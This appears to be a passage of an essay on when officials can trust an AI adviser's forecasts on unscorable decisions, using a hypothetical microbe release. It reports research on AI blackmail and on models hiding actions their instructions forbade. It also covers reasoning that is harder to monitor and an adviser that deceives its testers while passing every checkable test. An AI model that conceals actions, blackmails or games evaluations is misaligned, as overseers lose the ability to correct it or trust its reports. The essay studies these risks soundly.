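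Kutasov and colleagues trained the model on thousands of dilemmas like those in the test, in which the AI behaved well. This still left misbehaviour at 15%. Examples in which the AI also explained its ethical reasons reduced it to about 3%, and a larger set of these, about 85 million tokens (units of text), reduced it to about 1%. But training on dilemmas like the test did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits. The researchers call this approach risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without reducing it much in general.

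Training that looked less like the test carried over better. In one data set, users faced ethical dilemmas and the AI gave thoughtful advice. Training on only 3 million tokens of this data matched the best result on the fictional dilemmas and produced the model that did best on a broader audit. Another experiment used stories about AI systems behaving well and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. The rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%.

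The experiments mostly used small and medium-sized models, and Kutasov and colleagues say they can't rule out harmful behaviour in situations their tests don't cover. The broad audits bring the evidence closer to the microbe decision, but they consist of cases that researchers can score, so they can't show how a system behaves when nobody can judge the answer.

Later evidence from the same company is less encouraging. Lindsey (2026), writing for the Anthropic team that studies how models work internally, reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalizes poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

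Reading an AI adviser's written reasoning is becoming a less reliable way for officials to catch it misleading them. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Claude and other AI systems have tried to cover up actions that their instructions did not allow. Lindsey's team is therefore working on ways to inspect models' internal activity directly.

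### Relying on AI where nobody can check

Carlsmith is cautiously hopeful that people can learn when to trust AI on such questions. He distinguishes between judging a piece of work and judging the process that produced it. A police investigator believes a detailed alibi partly because the story is consistent and partly because she doubts the suspect could invent it. A very capable AI system could invent a detailed and consistent case for permitting the microbe, so officials would also need evidence about the system itself.

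Carlsmith suggests studying how AI systems generalize from questions people can check to questions they can't. If people can check physics problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2 but not level 3, they can train a system on level 1 and test it on level 2 to get some idea of how it would do on level 3. For policy questions, researchers could build a simulated society, ask the AI system what different policies would do, and run the simulation to check its answers. AI systems could do much of this work, because people can check experiments more easily than arguments. But Carlsmith warns that the method fails if the system is deliberately misleading its testers, since it could behave well at every level they can check.

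A more basic difficulty, according to Bowkis and colleagues, is that people can't measure how well skill on an easier task carries over to the real one if they can't evaluate the real one. A simulated farming economy would help with the microbe only if it contained the processes that matter, and for a new organism nobody knows which those are.

Bowkis and colleagues also worry about how AI systems combine evidence. Suppose the adviser supports permission with ten studies that all assume the microbe can't exchange genes with its wild relatives. If there is a 20% chance that this assumption is false, there is the same chance that all ten are worthless, however convincing each one looks. As a partial remedy, they propose testing whether AI help leads non-specialists to the right answers on problems that only specialists can check.

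AI systems can do excellent research when success is easy to measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents developed training methods to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and flattery. Their best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who each had up to eight hours. The AI's best methods also worked on a separate test, in long conversations designed to reveal misbehaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues note that each fix was judged against an objective benchmark rather than by a fallible person. Six-month forecasts can also be checked objectively, but the microbe decision can't, so this success doesn't answer Bowkis and colleagues' objection.

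Critics of deferring to superforecasters on AI accept deferring to someone who has a record on the subject in question, belongs to a field that reliably selects people for being right, such as mathematics, or keeps making arguments that hold up. They think superforecasters fail these tests on AI because they have underestimated its progress and often know little about the technology. An AI adviser might pass more of the tests. It may know more microbiology than any superforecaster, and specialists can check many of its arguments. But like everyone else, it has no record on self-spreading microbes.

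Defenders of deference reply that decisions like this one depend on biology, regulation, farming and public opinion, and nobody has a record covering all four. They grant that the lack of a clear expert is probably some reason to trust one's own opinion more, but they think people greatly overrate that reason. They think several fairly independent forecasts probably beat any single person's opinion. They add that someone who defers only to arguments she finds convincing is still relying on her own judgment.

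The defenders are right that officials' own guesses may be no better than the adviser's. That justifies including its forecast among others, but not permitting an irreversible release on that forecast alone. If AI systems tend to make the same mistakes, combining their forecasts also helps less than combining human ones would.

### What the record can still justify

A bad record is a good reason to reject an adviser. A system that misreads evidence, contradicts itself or ignores base rates on six-month questions will probably do the same on the microbe. Some of the strengths behind an excellent record, such as finding news quickly, will help much less there. So a bad record should lower trust more than a comparably good record raises it. This fits the results of the one-hour forecasting test, which identified weak forecasters better than elite ones.

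The record also supports trusting the parts of the adviser's argument that resemble its scored questions. Those parts are the short-range questions, such as whether the microbe survives the winter in enclosed plots, how far it spreads in a season and whether neighbouring countries ban crops grown with it. The government can create more of these questions by allowing a contained trial first and asking for forecasts of the results.

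Good answers to checkable questions can't make up for a weak step elsewhere in an argument. Suppose the case for allowing a microbe's release has five independent steps, all of which must hold. Four are checkable, and the adviser's record justifies 95% confidence in each. The fifth is that the microbe will never acquire harmful genes in the wild, and nobody can justify more than 50% confidence in it. Confidence in the whole argument is then at most 0.95⁴ × 0.5, or about 41%. Certainty about the other four steps would raise that only to 50%.

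Officials can also check how the adviser used its evidence. On the question about the Nigerian university strike, the agent that Liptay and colleagues studied noted during its research that the union would meet before deciding on its next step, but it left this out of its final argument and predicted a strike. A reader who compared the research notes with the final argument could have spotted the omission before the outcome was known. But the reviewers examined only forecasts that scored badly or did worse than a stronger forecaster's, so they could have missed cases where the agent was right for bad reasons, which a forecasting record doesn't reveal either.

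Finally, the record can help the government choose between advisers when it has no better evidence. The table applies the carry-over rule to an adviser 2 SD above average on scored questions. The rule multiplies the adviser's edge by the correlation between the two kinds of question.

| Target questions | Correlation | Basis for the correlation | Expected edge | Chance of beating the average adviser |
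|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar questions a year later | 0.37 to 0.65 | Measured among human forecasters | 0.7 to 1.3 SD | 79% to 96% |
| Another subject, still short-range | 0.55 to 0.82 | Measured among 8 to 11 AI models, on politics and economics | 1.1 to 1.6 SD | 91% to over 99% |
| The microbe decision | 0.02 to 0.35 | Mostly guesses | 0.04 to 0.7 SD | 52% to 77% |

The range for the microbe decision starts from a correlation of 0.55, the lower figure for a change of subject. It then allows for two further changes whose effects nobody has measured, from months to decades and from ordinary forecasts to conditional advice about something unprecedented. The correlation falls to 0.35 if each of these two changes preserves 80% of it, to 0.14 if each preserves half, and to 0.02 if each preserves a fifth. This multiplication assumes that each change disturbs the advisers' ranking independently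 of the others.

Even the higher figures would make little difference to a single decision. Suppose an average adviser picks the better option 60% of the time on decisions like this one, and each SD of skill adds 5 percentage points (both numbers are guesses). The adviser with the excellent record would then pick the better option about 61.4% of the time if the correlation is 0.14, and about 63.5% of the time if it is 0.35. That is enough to prefer it to an average adviser, all else being equal, but not to change a decision that the government would otherwise make with any confidence.

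These figures hold only if the adviser is honest, which it may not be. Suppose a misleading adviser would steer the government to the better option only 20% of the time. With a correlation of 0.14, a 3.4% chance that the adviser with the good record is misleading would cancel its advantage over an average adviser known to be honest. With a correlation of 0.35, the chance would have to be about 8%. Officials who think the chance is higher than that should choose the average adviser, if they have good reason to believe it is honest.
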